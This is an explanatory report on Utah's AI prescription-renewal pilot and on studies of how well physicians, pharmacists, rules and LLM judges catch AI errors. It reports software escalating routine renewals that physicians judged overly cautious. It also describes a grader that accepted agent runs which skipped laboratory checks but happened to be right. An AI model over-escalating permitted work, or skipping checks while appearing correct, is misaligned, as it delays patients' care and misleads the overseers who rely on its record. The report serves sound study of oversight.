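In May, the state published figures for the first five months. According to TechTarget, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information for the other 9%. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

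#### Where the 97% comes from

Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains how this figure was calculated in the state's data sheet. When the first physician wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore found it appropriate in about two thirds of the cases that the first had questioned.

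The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000.

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had reviewed all the recommended renewals and been as strict as the first ones, they would also have questioned 9%. Both physicians questioned 3%, so the second would have questioned another 6% that the first had approved, and both would have approved only 85%.

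The same recommendations could therefore score 97% if approval from either physician is enough, 91% if the first physician must approve, or 85% if both must. In an ordinary clinic, one doctor usually decides, so the closer comparison is the single reviewer, who questioned about one renewal in 11.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This fits the calculation above, in which two physicians would agree on 88% of renewals (both approving 85% and both questioning 3%). The result is reassuring if the disagreements are ordinary differences of opinion, but less so if the physicians disagreed because they had too little information, since they judged each renewal on what the software had gathered.

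#### Making the software less cautious

The state welcomed the excess caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

This could help patients, but it might also let through some renewals that the software now correctly stops. Suppose a change released half of the 87 overcautious escalations in the table and one in 20 of the 193 appropriate ones. About 43 more patients would get their drug without a needless delay, but about 10 more would get a recommendation that should have gone to a physician. The company would also need new agreement figures, because the old ones would describe an earlier version of the software.

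### January to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the Utah radio station KUER published it on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which relays the figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed.

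The AI therefore completed less than 26% of requests. That seems to conflict with the earlier 72%, which would mean about 1,670 recommended renewals if it applied to all 2,317 requests. The 72% probably covers only cases in which the patient finished the interview and the software reached a decision. The software may also have started recommending renewal much less often after May.

Nonalgorithmic does not explain what happened to the other 1,700 or more requests. Some people may have given up, asked for a drug outside the formulary or failed the identity check. The software may have passed others to a physician. Someone who tried the service out of curiosity loses nothing by giving up, but a patient with three tablets left may go without treatment.

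#### The 13 renewals

It is also unclear how many reviewed renewals the 13 came from. If they were all among the fewer than 600 requests that the AI completed, they made up at least 2.2%. With only 13 cases out of 600, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 1.2% to 3.7% because of chance alone.

These records could be consistent with the earlier ones. If the AI completed almost 600 cases, including escalations, and recommended renewal in 72% of them, it would have recommended about 430 renewals. The 13 cases are 3% of 430, so they could be the 3% left over from the company's 97%, meaning the cases that neither physician approved. This is only a guess, because the 97% covers five months and the 13 cases come from nine.

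Nonalgorithmic does not name the drugs or give the physicians' reasons, which would be more useful than the total. Thirteen patients slightly late for a cholesterol test would be much less worrying than one whose drug had begun to damage their kidneys. Doctronic's mild risk ratings from the first months do not establish how serious the cases were, because they cannot include later cases and the company assigned them itself.

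### What the figures can support

The results so far are consistent with the software handling most routine renewals sensibly, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so safely without a physician.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the published percentages. They may have been fair, but their employer benefits from high agreement. The state has since begun an independent review. According to Nonalgorithmic, 10 volunteer clinicians are doing it, not an official auditor. The volunteers should have less reason to favour the company, but they will find missing lab results only if they can see more of the patient's record than the first reviewers did.

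#### No comparison group

The same physicians did not review renewals from an ordinary clinic for comparison. The software would be doing about as well as usual care if they also wanted more information for 9% of clinic renewals, but much worse if they wanted it for only 2%. The state could test this cheaply by mixing clinic renewals into the reviewers' queue without telling them which were which.

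The patients also chose to use the service, so they may differ from other patients. Partly for this reason, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its May memorandum that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are. Doctronic's users may be healthier than average because they feel well enough to skip a visit, or sicker because they have lost their regular doctor. Without knowing which, the state cannot predict how the software would perform with other patients.

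Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" and that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second drug. They evidently find the service convenient. To show that it also improves treatment, the company would need to compare how often its users run out of tablets with how often similar patients elsewhere do.

#### No reported harm

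Doctronic also reports no adverse events. This is encouraging, but a physician working with the software could stop a dangerous renewal before it harmed the patient. The result therefore cannot show what would have happened if the software had sent every recommendation straight to the pharmacy.

Some harm also takes time to appear. A 90-day renewal issued at the end of September lasts until late December, so figures up to September miss most of that period. Slow kidney damage from a drug may go unnoticed until the next blood test. And if another clinic or a hospital treats the patient, Doctronic may never learn of the harm.

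#### Sample size

Even a record with no serious errors would leave considerable uncertainty about the error rate at this scale. Suppose each renewal has the same independent chance *p* of a serious error. The chance of finding none in *n* renewals is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%.

The table shows the bound for different numbers of cases, and how many errors a million renewals would produce at that rate.

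| Cases reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Errors in a million renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a pilot with no problems in 250 cases can still be too small to rule out thousands of errors in wider use. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Ordinary care also produces errors at scale, so the fairest test is which of the two produces more.

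If Doctronic has completed about 600 renewals without harming anyone, the lowest upper bound it could claim on the rate of harm is the 0.5% in the second row. That bound doubles to 1% if the company hears about only half of the harm its renewals cause, and rises to 5% if it hears about only a tenth.

The cases are also not fully independent, because many patients renew several drugs. If 600 renewals came from 300 patients with two renewals each, and the same missing kidney result affected both of a patient's renewals, the sample would contain only 300 independent cases, and the bound would again be about 1%.

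The 13 renewals that both physicians questioned are more informative than the absence of reported harm. At that rate (2.2%), a million automatic renewals would include about 22,000 that two physicians would have questioned. Most of those patients might be fine, since a missing test often turns out normal, but that is a lot of patients to leave to a later review, particularly if a physician looks at only one renewal in ten.

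### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board objected to the pilot before the state published any of these percentages. At a March board meeting attended by Zach Boyd of the AI policy office, several members said the company was essentially practising medicine without a licence. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith: "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths."

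The members also wanted to know who would be liable for mistakes, and some objected to particular drugs on the formulary. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because patients decide whether to use the service. A doctor who wants to see a patient before renewing a drug may therefore find that Doctronic has already renewed it.

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and adjust the dose if needed. Without this, patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. The board also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it starts.

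Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. Such changes are a reason to reassess patients at each renewal, but ordinary clinics do not always do so either. The board compared the pilot with good practice, while the state tends to compare it with common practice.

#### The state's reply

The state refused a day later. In a joint reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI policy office wrote that a physician was reviewing every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They noted that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting, as Utah's open meetings law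 intends.

According to the reply, the medical professionals had suggested many changes and the pilot had adopted many of them. The reply did not indicate whether they had supported the plan overall. KUER asked the Department of Commerce for the professionals' conclusions and got no immediate answer. In a separate statement, the department told KUER that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions".

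Physician review is a good reason not to treat the first phase as an emergency. If the physicians review carefully, suspending the pilot in April would have prevented little harm and delayed some prescriptions. But review in the first phase does not resolve the board's concern about the later phases. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

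#### Critics and supporters

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call and urged Utah to review the legality and safety of AI renewals first. The American College of Physicians stressed that renewals are often more complex than they look, because a patient's symptoms, other illnesses and how they actually take the drug can change.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch, though he does not oppose AI prescribing. Doctronic could have collected much of this data by running its software in the background at a clinic, which would have required no change in the rules. The first phase produces similar evidence, but from patients who are already using the service.

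The pilot's supporters emphasise access. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the pilot as affordable care that doctors are trying to slow down. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of the roughly 190 drugs low risk but warns that accepting one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger one.

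#### What changed

The pilot continued, but the board gained more influence. According to minutes that the Utah Medical Board (2026) signed in July, Smith asked whether the board could propose a working group or peer review committee with the AI policy office. The working group now exists. The state has also asked the board to help assess how the current pilots are performing and to evaluate about 40 new proposals. That is a lot for practising clinicians to examine closely, so outside evaluators may do much of the detailed work.

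The state's slides list several other changes, including outside validation of Doctronic's data, clearer terms on liability, and better requirements for health records and continuity of care. The record requirements may have narrowed the main information gap, but the slides give no details of them, and the public documents do not show by how much the gap has narrowed.

Accounts also differ on how many drugs the state removed from the formulary. The slides mention one, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. The slides are undated, and the state may have prepared them before it removed the second drug.

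### Where the pilots stand in December 2026

The latest public accounts of Doctronic's review phase date from October, when Origo reported that a physician still had to approve every recommended renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) also described the pilot as limited and subject to oversight. Neither the state nor the company appears to have announced a move to the second phase since then, so there is no public sign that any Doctronic renewal has gone out without prior review.

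Each medication group needs 250 filled prescriptions to advance to the second phase, so a broad move is unlikely with so few completed requests. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals. If only those count, at most two groups could advance, and only if requests were concentrated in those groups. Filling 250 prescriptions in each of the formulary's nine drug classes would take almost three years at the average pace from January to September.

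Doctronic could speed this up by attracting more patients or completing more of their requests. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add drugs to the formulary once the system has proved safe, and that it has talked to regulators in Arizona. If another state accepted the Utah results as sufficient, Doctronic could reach many more patients before anyone had measured the rarer risks.

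#### Whether the agreement was extended

The agreement's original 12-month term ended in late October 2026. Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, so the public did not know about the service for more than two months of the term.

Neither side appears to have announced an extension. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available to people in Utah, so the state has probably extended the agreement or made another arrangement. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the state's programme can give companies regulatory relief for one to three years, so an extension is possible. But the Nonalgorithmic article is weak evidence of the service's legal status, which the state could easily clarify by publishing the current agreement.

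#### Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI

Nolla has offered prescriptions for only two months, which is a short time to find out whether the treatments work or irritate patients' skin. Its case numbers could grow faster than Doctronic's because acne is common and the service covers only one condition. August AI must notify the state before it starts, and there seem to be no public reports that it has done so.

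Legion has had its pilot agreement since March but appears not to have published its number of patients or its agreement rate. Its first target is a strict one of more than 98% agreement. Doctronic's early results would have missed that target on either count, the first physician's (91%) or the more generous one (97%).

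## Studies of whether checks catch errors

Utah's agreement rates measure how often physicians endorsed the software's recommendations. Nobody independently established which recommendations were wrong, so the rates can't be used to determine how many errors the physicians would have caught. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors or have a separate panel of experts identify them first. Most studies that do this are about diagnosis, so they apply only indirectly to prescription renewals.

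### Physicians who see flawed advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should have caught its error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and summarises an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

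*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

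Physicians offered flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. If the score averages all six cases and the three sound recommendations did no harm, scores on the three cases with flawed advice fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

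However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference reflects both the bad advice that misled some physicians and the lack of the good advice that helped the other group.

#### Small and large versions of the same result

Automation bias can look trivial or serious depending on which decisions researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI for examining lung tissue. Pathologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those assessments, so pathologists switched from a correct answer to its wrong one in 10% of the assessments where it made an error.

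The 0.2% figure reflects both a good AI system and its reviewers. The one-in-ten figure is a better measure of how well the reviewers catch errors. A company whose software rarely made mistakes could truthfully report the smaller figure even if its reviewers caught very few of them.

Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), asked experts whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure, which prescription renewal queues also involve, did not make such reversals more frequent but did make the experts' estimates less accurate.

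#### Advice with sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the evidence behind a recommendation helps. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer.

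With the AI's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where at least one did.

These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the sources, so physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. Still, the same problem can arise with renewals. An agent could cite a guideline that recommends lisinopril for high blood pressure and a pharmacy record that shows regular supplies. Both sources could be accurate without showing that the woman's potassium is 5.8.

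#### Decisions about drugs, and a real clinic

In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses. They also judged the drug more effective for these patients, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the AI was. Reviewers may therefore fail to learn from results that contradict the software.

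*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more encouraging evidence from a randomised trial in a real clinic, where an AI system prepared patients' information for some specialists. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes which physicians had received its help, and did little better than guessing. The physicians were evidently not copying the AI's assessments wholesale. But they may have paid its assessments little attention, so the result does not show that they caught its errors.

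#### A warning light

Better design can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families.

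Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. A company could cheaply add such a light to a renewal queue. It would direct reviewers to errors that other models can recognise, but it might make them less careful with a case marked green when the record lacks a crucial blood test.

Errors were far more common in all these experiments than they would be in a renewal queue. A physician has good reason to become suspicious after finding three bad recommendations in six cases, but little reason to expect the next renewal to be dangerous after approving 200 sound ones in a row.

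### Guardrailed AMIE: the AI asks, a physician decides later

In the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, a physician watched each of AMIE's conversations live, which takes the physician at least as long as the conversation itself. Google has also tested a version that a physician reviews after the conversation, called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

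The AI agent g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give them a diagnosis or any advice about their own case. A second AI agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician sees the note and message next to the full transcript. The physician can edit the text, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This is prior review, since the physician is supposed to approve any medical advice before it reaches the patient.

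The researchers used 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted an interview, and other physicians later rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
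|---|---|---|---|
| Interview gave no individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The AI did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures, but the clinicians were doing an unfamiliar task. Physicians normally explain their thinking as they go, and they had no training in withholding it.

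#### Time and quality

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. This saving is useful but modest compared with what a company gains when physicians check only one renewal in ten. Reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

The physician's review did not reliably improve g-AMIE's output. The physician's edits improved the list of diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent raters thought the physician had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases.

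Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers did consistently correct invented or misremembered details, and that their edits tended to improve the recommended follow-up. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could find that error by comparing the note with the transcript. The raters and reviewers may have had different ideas of what a good note is for, and the reviewers had no special training.

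The cases had known answers, and the actors had the information needed to reach them, so the study tested how well physicians correct an AI's reasoning. It did not test whether they would notice that an important result was missing from the file.

### What prescribers want before they give up the sign-off

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers how much checking AI needs. The respondents were 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and 4 physician assistants. Because 86% already used AI in their jobs, the results are unlikely to reflect unfamiliarity with the technology. They may not represent prescribers elsewhere, though, since most respondents worked for a single university-associated hospital system.

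Few respondents supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was about 5% or less for both groups of patients. Support thus depended more on the drug's risk than on the patient's complexity. That fits Utah's approach of restricting the formulary, although most respondents did not support AI prescribing without sign-off even for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex problems.

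#### Escalation and override

The survey also described a system that stops and hands over a case when its confidence falls below a set level. The system's confidence is calibrated, so 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence are right. Of the respondents, 67% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism. This figure probably overstates how many would accept AI prescribing with the mechanism, because the question had no separate answer for people who oppose AI prescribing in any form.

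Even a calibrated system can be confident that a renewal is safe when it isn't. Suppose 98% of patients with regular lisinopril supplies and no warning signs in the record can safely continue. A calibrated system would be 98% confident that each of them can, including the woman with high potassium, who can't.

The survey asked clinicians what they would want to see once the AI had handed over a case. Despite its title, it did not ask how often they would overrule an AI or what should happen when they do. If several drugs were reasonable, 71% wanted a summary of the options with the AI's confidence in each. If the patient was unlike those in the AI's training data, 37% wanted that summary and 47% wanted only the clinical data. Showing only the data in that case protects clinicians from being swayed by a poor guess.

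#### Liability

Respondents then rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible five parties would be if a new prescription by an AI caused a serious reaction. In all four versions of the case, they gave the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsibility on average than the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and handed the case to the clinician, who agreed with the AI.

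Respondents assigned slightly less responsibility to a clinician who had agreed with a highly confident AI. If clinicians feel less responsible in that situation, they may check confident errors the least. Respondents rated patients least responsible in every version, even though they knew that the patient had consented to the AI.

In written comments, some clinicians refused to use AI if they would be blamed for its mistakes. One argued for keeping renewal requests because they help a clinician notice which patients are due for a visit. Even an agent that approves every request correctly could remove this reminder.

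### Automated checks

#### Interaction databases

An interaction database lists pairs of drugs that can cause harm together, usually with a severity rating. When someone enters a prescription, software pairs the new drug with each drug on the patient's list and shows an alert if the database includes that pair. The comparison is very reliable, but it covers only the drugs on the list. If a patient buys ibuprofen without a prescription and nobody records it, the software won't show an alert about its interaction with her lisinopril.

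There are also too many alerts. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians overrode as many as 95% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were clinically irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one. The same article cites an analysis of 68 trials in which rule-based decision support improved prescribing behaviour by only 4.4%.

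#### Stop rules and a second model

Ordinary software applies a fixed stop rule, such as a block on renewals above a certain potassium level, the same way every time. A busy person cannot dismiss the block unless the designers allow it. But if the software lets a renewal through when the test value is missing, the rule protects only patients who have had the test.

A second language model can look for problems that no rule covers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested rules and AI judges by planting faults in records of what clinical AI agents had done. The rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

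If the rules and the judges failed independently, they would both miss 3.8% of faults (0.29 × 0.13) and together catch about 96%. They caught 97%, so the two checks complemented each other well. However, the researchers planted the faults in the agents' recorded actions, where a checker could in principle find them, and a result at another clinic would not appear in those records.

The study also shows why a monitor should examine an agent's steps as well as the outcome. The benchmark's original grader, which relied on reference answers, caught 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had made the agent skip a laboratory check. In 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the agent correctly ordered nothing but never looked up the result that justified this, so it was right by luck and could have been wrong for a patient with a different result.

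#### False alarms

A monitor can catch nearly every unsafe answer if it flags enough answers. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians and an AI judge assessed 120 medical answers. Most of the physicians considered 8 of them unsafe. The judge flagged all 8 and about 45 others. Clinicians reviewing its flags would have had to read nearly half of the answers, and only about one flag in seven would have been correct.

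That would be impractical for a company with millions of conversations, so it would have to make the monitor less sensitive or use a better one. Another model, Claude Sonnet, did much better on a separate set of answers. Physicians could decide 46 of the cases where its rating differed from the stricter judge's, and in all 46 they found the answer safe, matching Sonnet's rating.

The human reviewers also needed checking. The researchers discarded one physician's reviews of that separate set because the physician had labelled 88% of the answers unsafe and given almost identical reasons for 79 of 90. The same physician had labelled 6% of the answers in the first set unsafe.

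### Pharmacists

US community pharmacists often don't have a patient's lab results, but they can question the patient or phone the prescriber. If an AI system issued the prescription, that call needs to reach a clinician who can look into the pharmacist's concern.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors pharmacists find in real prescriptions. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Senior colleagues had judged 62 of these inappropriate. Without AI, the junior pharmacists found 34 of the 62 (55%). With an AI system that checked each prescription against the drug's official information leaflet, they found 61 (98%) and took about half as long.

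The AI system alone flagged all 62 errors, so a pharmacist must have dismissed or overlooked one correct warning. The pharmacists mainly helped by removing false alarms. The AI alone flagged 15 acceptable prescriptions, compared with 5 when pharmacists were involved.

In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. A pharmacist with only a dispensing record could not compare the drug with the diagnosis. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions or confirmed contraindications, so Liu and colleagues could not test how well anyone detects them.

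Errors are harder to catch in hospital cases. Ong and colleagues gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 invented cases containing 91 planted errors. A typical case had 13 medication orders. The pharmacists' accuracy in finding the errors was 46% alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though chance could explain the difference. For errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52% and the pharmacists with the model found 66%. But the pharmacists were worse at finding wrong dosing schedules with the model (43%) than without it (52%).

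Pharmacists working alone found roughly half of the errors in both studies. These figures can't be applied directly to American pharmacies, which handle different prescriptions with less clinical information. American pharmacists may be better than the Shanghai juniors at catching a dose that looks wrong, but they will probably be much worse at catching a dangerous drug when the only sign of danger is a recent blood test.

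### Patients and incident reports

Patients can catch errors that nobody else can, such as a renewal for a drug their doctor told them to stop, but bad advice is harder for them to recognise. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3, most lay readers accepted even the less accurate answers.

Harm from advice also rarely leaves a clear record. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday and he has a heart attack on Sunday, the hospital will record the heart attack but may not know about the chatbot, and he might have waited anyway. Such cases would be hard to see in overall statistics because diagnostic errors already harm so many people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors of all kinds leave 795,000 Americans dead or permanently disabled each year.

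An incident reaches a database only if the patient or a clinician suspects the advice, finds the conversation, knows where to report it and takes the trouble to do so. In an invented example, if clinicians linked one in five harmful cases to the AI and reported one in ten of those, 98% of cases would go unreported.

The United States has no single destination for such a report. The table lists the main possibilities.

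| Where a report could go | What it receives | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| MedWatch, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reports from patients and clinicians about drugs and medical devices | The report may name the drug but not the software that renewed it |
| Institute for Safe Medication Practices | Reports of medication errors from professionals and the public | Advice to stay at home involves no drug |
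| Patient safety organisations | Confidential reports from hospitals and clinics | A consumer app is outside their care, and the public cannot read the reports |
| State licensing boards and, for the pilots, Utah's AI policy office | Complaints about professionals and companies | The patient has to know that something went wrong and who was responsible |
| The company that runs the agent | Complaints and feedback buttons | The company decides what to publish |

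Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused to the FDA. This duty applies to software only if the FDA treats it as a medical device, and several makers of consumer assistants state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous AI prescribing service.

A low number of incident reports is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the company also follows up a random sample of users.

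### How much several checks catch together

Layers of checks can reduce errors a great deal. Suppose 2% of an agent's decisions are wrong, software catches half of these, and a reviewer catches 60% of the rest. The share that gets through is

0.02 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004, or 0.4%.

In 100,000 decisions, 2,000 are wrong. The software stops 1,000 and the reviewer stops 600, so 400 reach patients.

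The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, meaning that the reviewer is as good at finding errors the software missed as at finding errors in general. The last factor should be the chance that the reviewer misses an error *given that the software missed it*. A study that tests the reviewer on all kinds of errors does not measure that chance.

That chance is higher when both checks lack the same information. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 errors depend on a fact missing from the record, such as a blood test at another clinic, so neither check can catch them. The software can still catch half of all errors by finding 1,000 of the 1,500 visible ones, and the reviewer, tested separately, can still catch 60% of all errors by finding 80% of the visible ones. But when the reviewer works after the software, only 500 visible errors remain. The reviewer stops 400 of them, so 600 errors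 get through, including the 500 that neither check could catch.

| Errors that neither check can see | Errors left after the software | Stopped by the reviewer | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the checks fail independently | 1,000 | 600 | 400 (0.4%) |
| 500 of 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 (0.6%) |
| 800 of 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 (0.8%) |

In every row, the software would catch 50% of errors and the reviewer 60% if each were tested separately. In the last row, the reviewer finds every visible error, and the result is the same as the reviewer would have achieved alone.

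More checks of the same kind help little. A pharmacist who also lacks the hidden facts could stop at most 100 of the 600 errors in the second row. A question or data feed that revealed half of those facts could prevent up to 250, even if reviewing did not improve.

Automation bias also makes the checks dependent on each other. If the software's approval makes reviewers less careful, so that they catch 40% of the remaining errors instead of 60%, then 600 get through even with a complete record. Dependence can also help when two checks look for different things. Together they can catch more errors than the simple calculation predicts, as the rules and AI judges did by a small margin.

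*Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore argues that a health system should test whether its clinicians and its model fail on the same cases. It could have the clinicians and the model judge the same renewals separately, then count the errors they share. Utah's agreement rates cannot provide that count, because physicians there see the software's recommendation first.

### Whether human review is still worth having

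As AI improves, human review may add little or even make decisions worse. The g-AMIE study gives some support for this, since the physicians' edits harmed the diagnoses more often than they helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. In the most recent, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Physicians did better with either workflow than with conventional resources, but they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

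A hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of wrong renewals but also stops 2% of sound ones. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer prevents 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals and needlessly stops 1,960 renewals. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the same reviewer prevents 120 errors and still needlessly stops about 2,000 renewals. A needless stop is usually a nuisance, but some patients will run out of a drug they need.

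A reviewer who is no better than the AI can still be useful if they catch some of its errors and don't overturn too many of its good decisions. In Ong's study, pharmacists working with the model found more of the serious errors than the model did alone. In Liu's study, pharmacists removed two thirds of the AI's false alarms but missed one error in doing so.

In the trials where AI alone did as well as physicians, both worked from a prepared case. In practice, a clinician can phone an urgent care clinic, remember that a patient tends to play down symptoms, or order a blood test. Reviewers lose these advantages if the company gives them only the agent's summary and a minute to read it. An agent could also gain some of these advantages, for instance by requesting records from other clinics.

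Accountability is a separate reason to involve a clinician. A named clinician can explain a decision to the patient and, because their licence is at stake, has a motive to refuse approval when the evidence is weak. But LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians may be held responsible for decisions they have no real way to check. In that case, a clinician's signature gives the patient someone to complain to but does little to prevent errors.

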